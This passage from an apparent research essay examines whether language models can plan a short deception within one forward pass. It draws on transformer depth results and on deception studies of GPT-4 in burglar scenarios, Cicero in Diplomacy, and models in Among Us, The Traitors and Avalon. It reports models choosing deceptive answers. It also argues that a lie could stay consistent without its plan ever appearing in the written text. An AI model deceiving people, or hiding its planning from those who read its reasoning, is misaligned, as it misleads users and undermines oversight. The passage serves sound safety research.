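Multiplication is nevertheless hard for models to learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to long-range dependencies. A digit in the middle of a product depends on several pairs of digits that are far apart in the text, and on carries from lower places. With standard training, small transformers got less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. A two-layer model learned the task perfectly when its training began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them. Another two-layer model reached 99% when training also required it to predict a running sum internally. These models used several forward passes because they wrote the answer one digit at a time, but they wrote no intermediate results.

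Two layers were therefore enough, and the obstacle was training. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* likewise presents the failure as one that scaling alone cannot fix. The result partly supports the sceptics, because it confirms that training can fail to find a useful algorithm that a model could express. But it gives no reason to think that deception is harder to learn than multiplication, since the two tasks depend on different information.

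The sceptics have a stronger case about arbitrary programs that contain loops, because a loop can encode the five-cup problem. They are also right that what a model does over thousands of written tokens is little evidence of what it can do in one pass.

The claim that deception takes about six steps is plausible for a simple lie, but those steps may take many layers. The three lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were spread over more than half of its layers, so six steps that each took as many layers as one lookback would not fit in the model. A model trained more on such reasoning might need fewer layers per step.

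The argument from predicting liars is good evidence about short lies but weaker evidence about planning. A story often reveals the liar's plan before the lie, as the one about David does, so the model only has to continue the story. A long speech takes many forward passes, but the hidden computation is never deeper than a single pass. A model can still work out the same short plan again at every word, so its lie would stay consistent even if the plan never appeared in the text.

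The depth results therefore do not rule out a short deception planned in one pass. They also do not show that one is likely, because they do not cover whether training would give a model a reason to deceive.

### Experiments with one target and with many

Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the simplest case. In one kind of scenario, a burglar is looking for an expensive item in one of two rooms, and the model must choose which room to point him to. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer in 99% of these first-order tasks. In second-order tasks, the burglar expects a trick, so the model can mislead him by pointing to the room that holds the item. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 chose this answer 71% of the time.

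Neither task requires much depth, because each extra order of suspicion reverses the best answer and the model only has to determine whether the number of reversals is odd or even. The second-order score is also ambiguous, because an honest model would point to the correct room. GPT-4 lied in almost all the first-order tasks, so it was clearly not following a rule of honesty, but some of its second-order answers may have been truthful for reasons other than a double bluff.

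The board game Diplomacy is closer to Eve's situation, because seven players negotiate in private and can compare what they heard. Nguyen cites a 2024 study of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and others. In the study, Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled with deception and persuasion, so its wins are better evidence of good strategy than of skill at managing other players' beliefs.

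In social-deduction games, a few players have secret roles that the others try to uncover, which makes deception harder to avoid. In *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of the game, in which impostors kill members of a crew and then try to avert suspicion by talking to the others. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Developers use this kind of training to produce reasoning models, but it also changes other abilities, so the result does not isolate the effect of written reasoning. Pedro Curvo's *The Traitors* (2025) found a similar imbalance in GPT-4o, which deceived other players well but was unusually easy to fool, though the study had only ten runs per model.

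One possible reason for the imbalance is that the liar has less to work out. An impostor knows who the impostors are, but if there are two among six players, a loyal player starts with ten possible pairs. The loyal player also can't judge each player independently, because evidence against one makes the others look more innocent.

Shahab Rahimirad and colleagues studied this side of the problem in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), using Avalon, a game in which disloyal players can sabotage missions. The largest reasoning models played well but needed a lot of written reasoning, and smaller models distilled from them did much worse. The researchers then built a system in which a probabilistic program infers who is disloyal and a language model handles the conversation. The system won 67% of its games in a controlled study with human players.

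The need for long reasoning in Avalon is not evidence of a depth barrier, because a circuit could check all ten possible pairs of disloyal players against all the missions at once. Roles stay the same throughout the game, and a failed mission only rules out pairs in which neither player took part. The written reasoning probably helps models interpret what players say and combine the evidence reliably, much as translating stories into lists of actions helped GPT-4o on theory-of-mind tests.

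A game based on Eve's ring could test the prediction about written steps more directly. Researchers would vary the number of listeners and the length of the gossip chains separately, and score each reply by whether it fits everything the listener has heard. A model that replies without written reasoning should make more errors as the chains get longer, but adding listeners who never talk to each other should make little difference.
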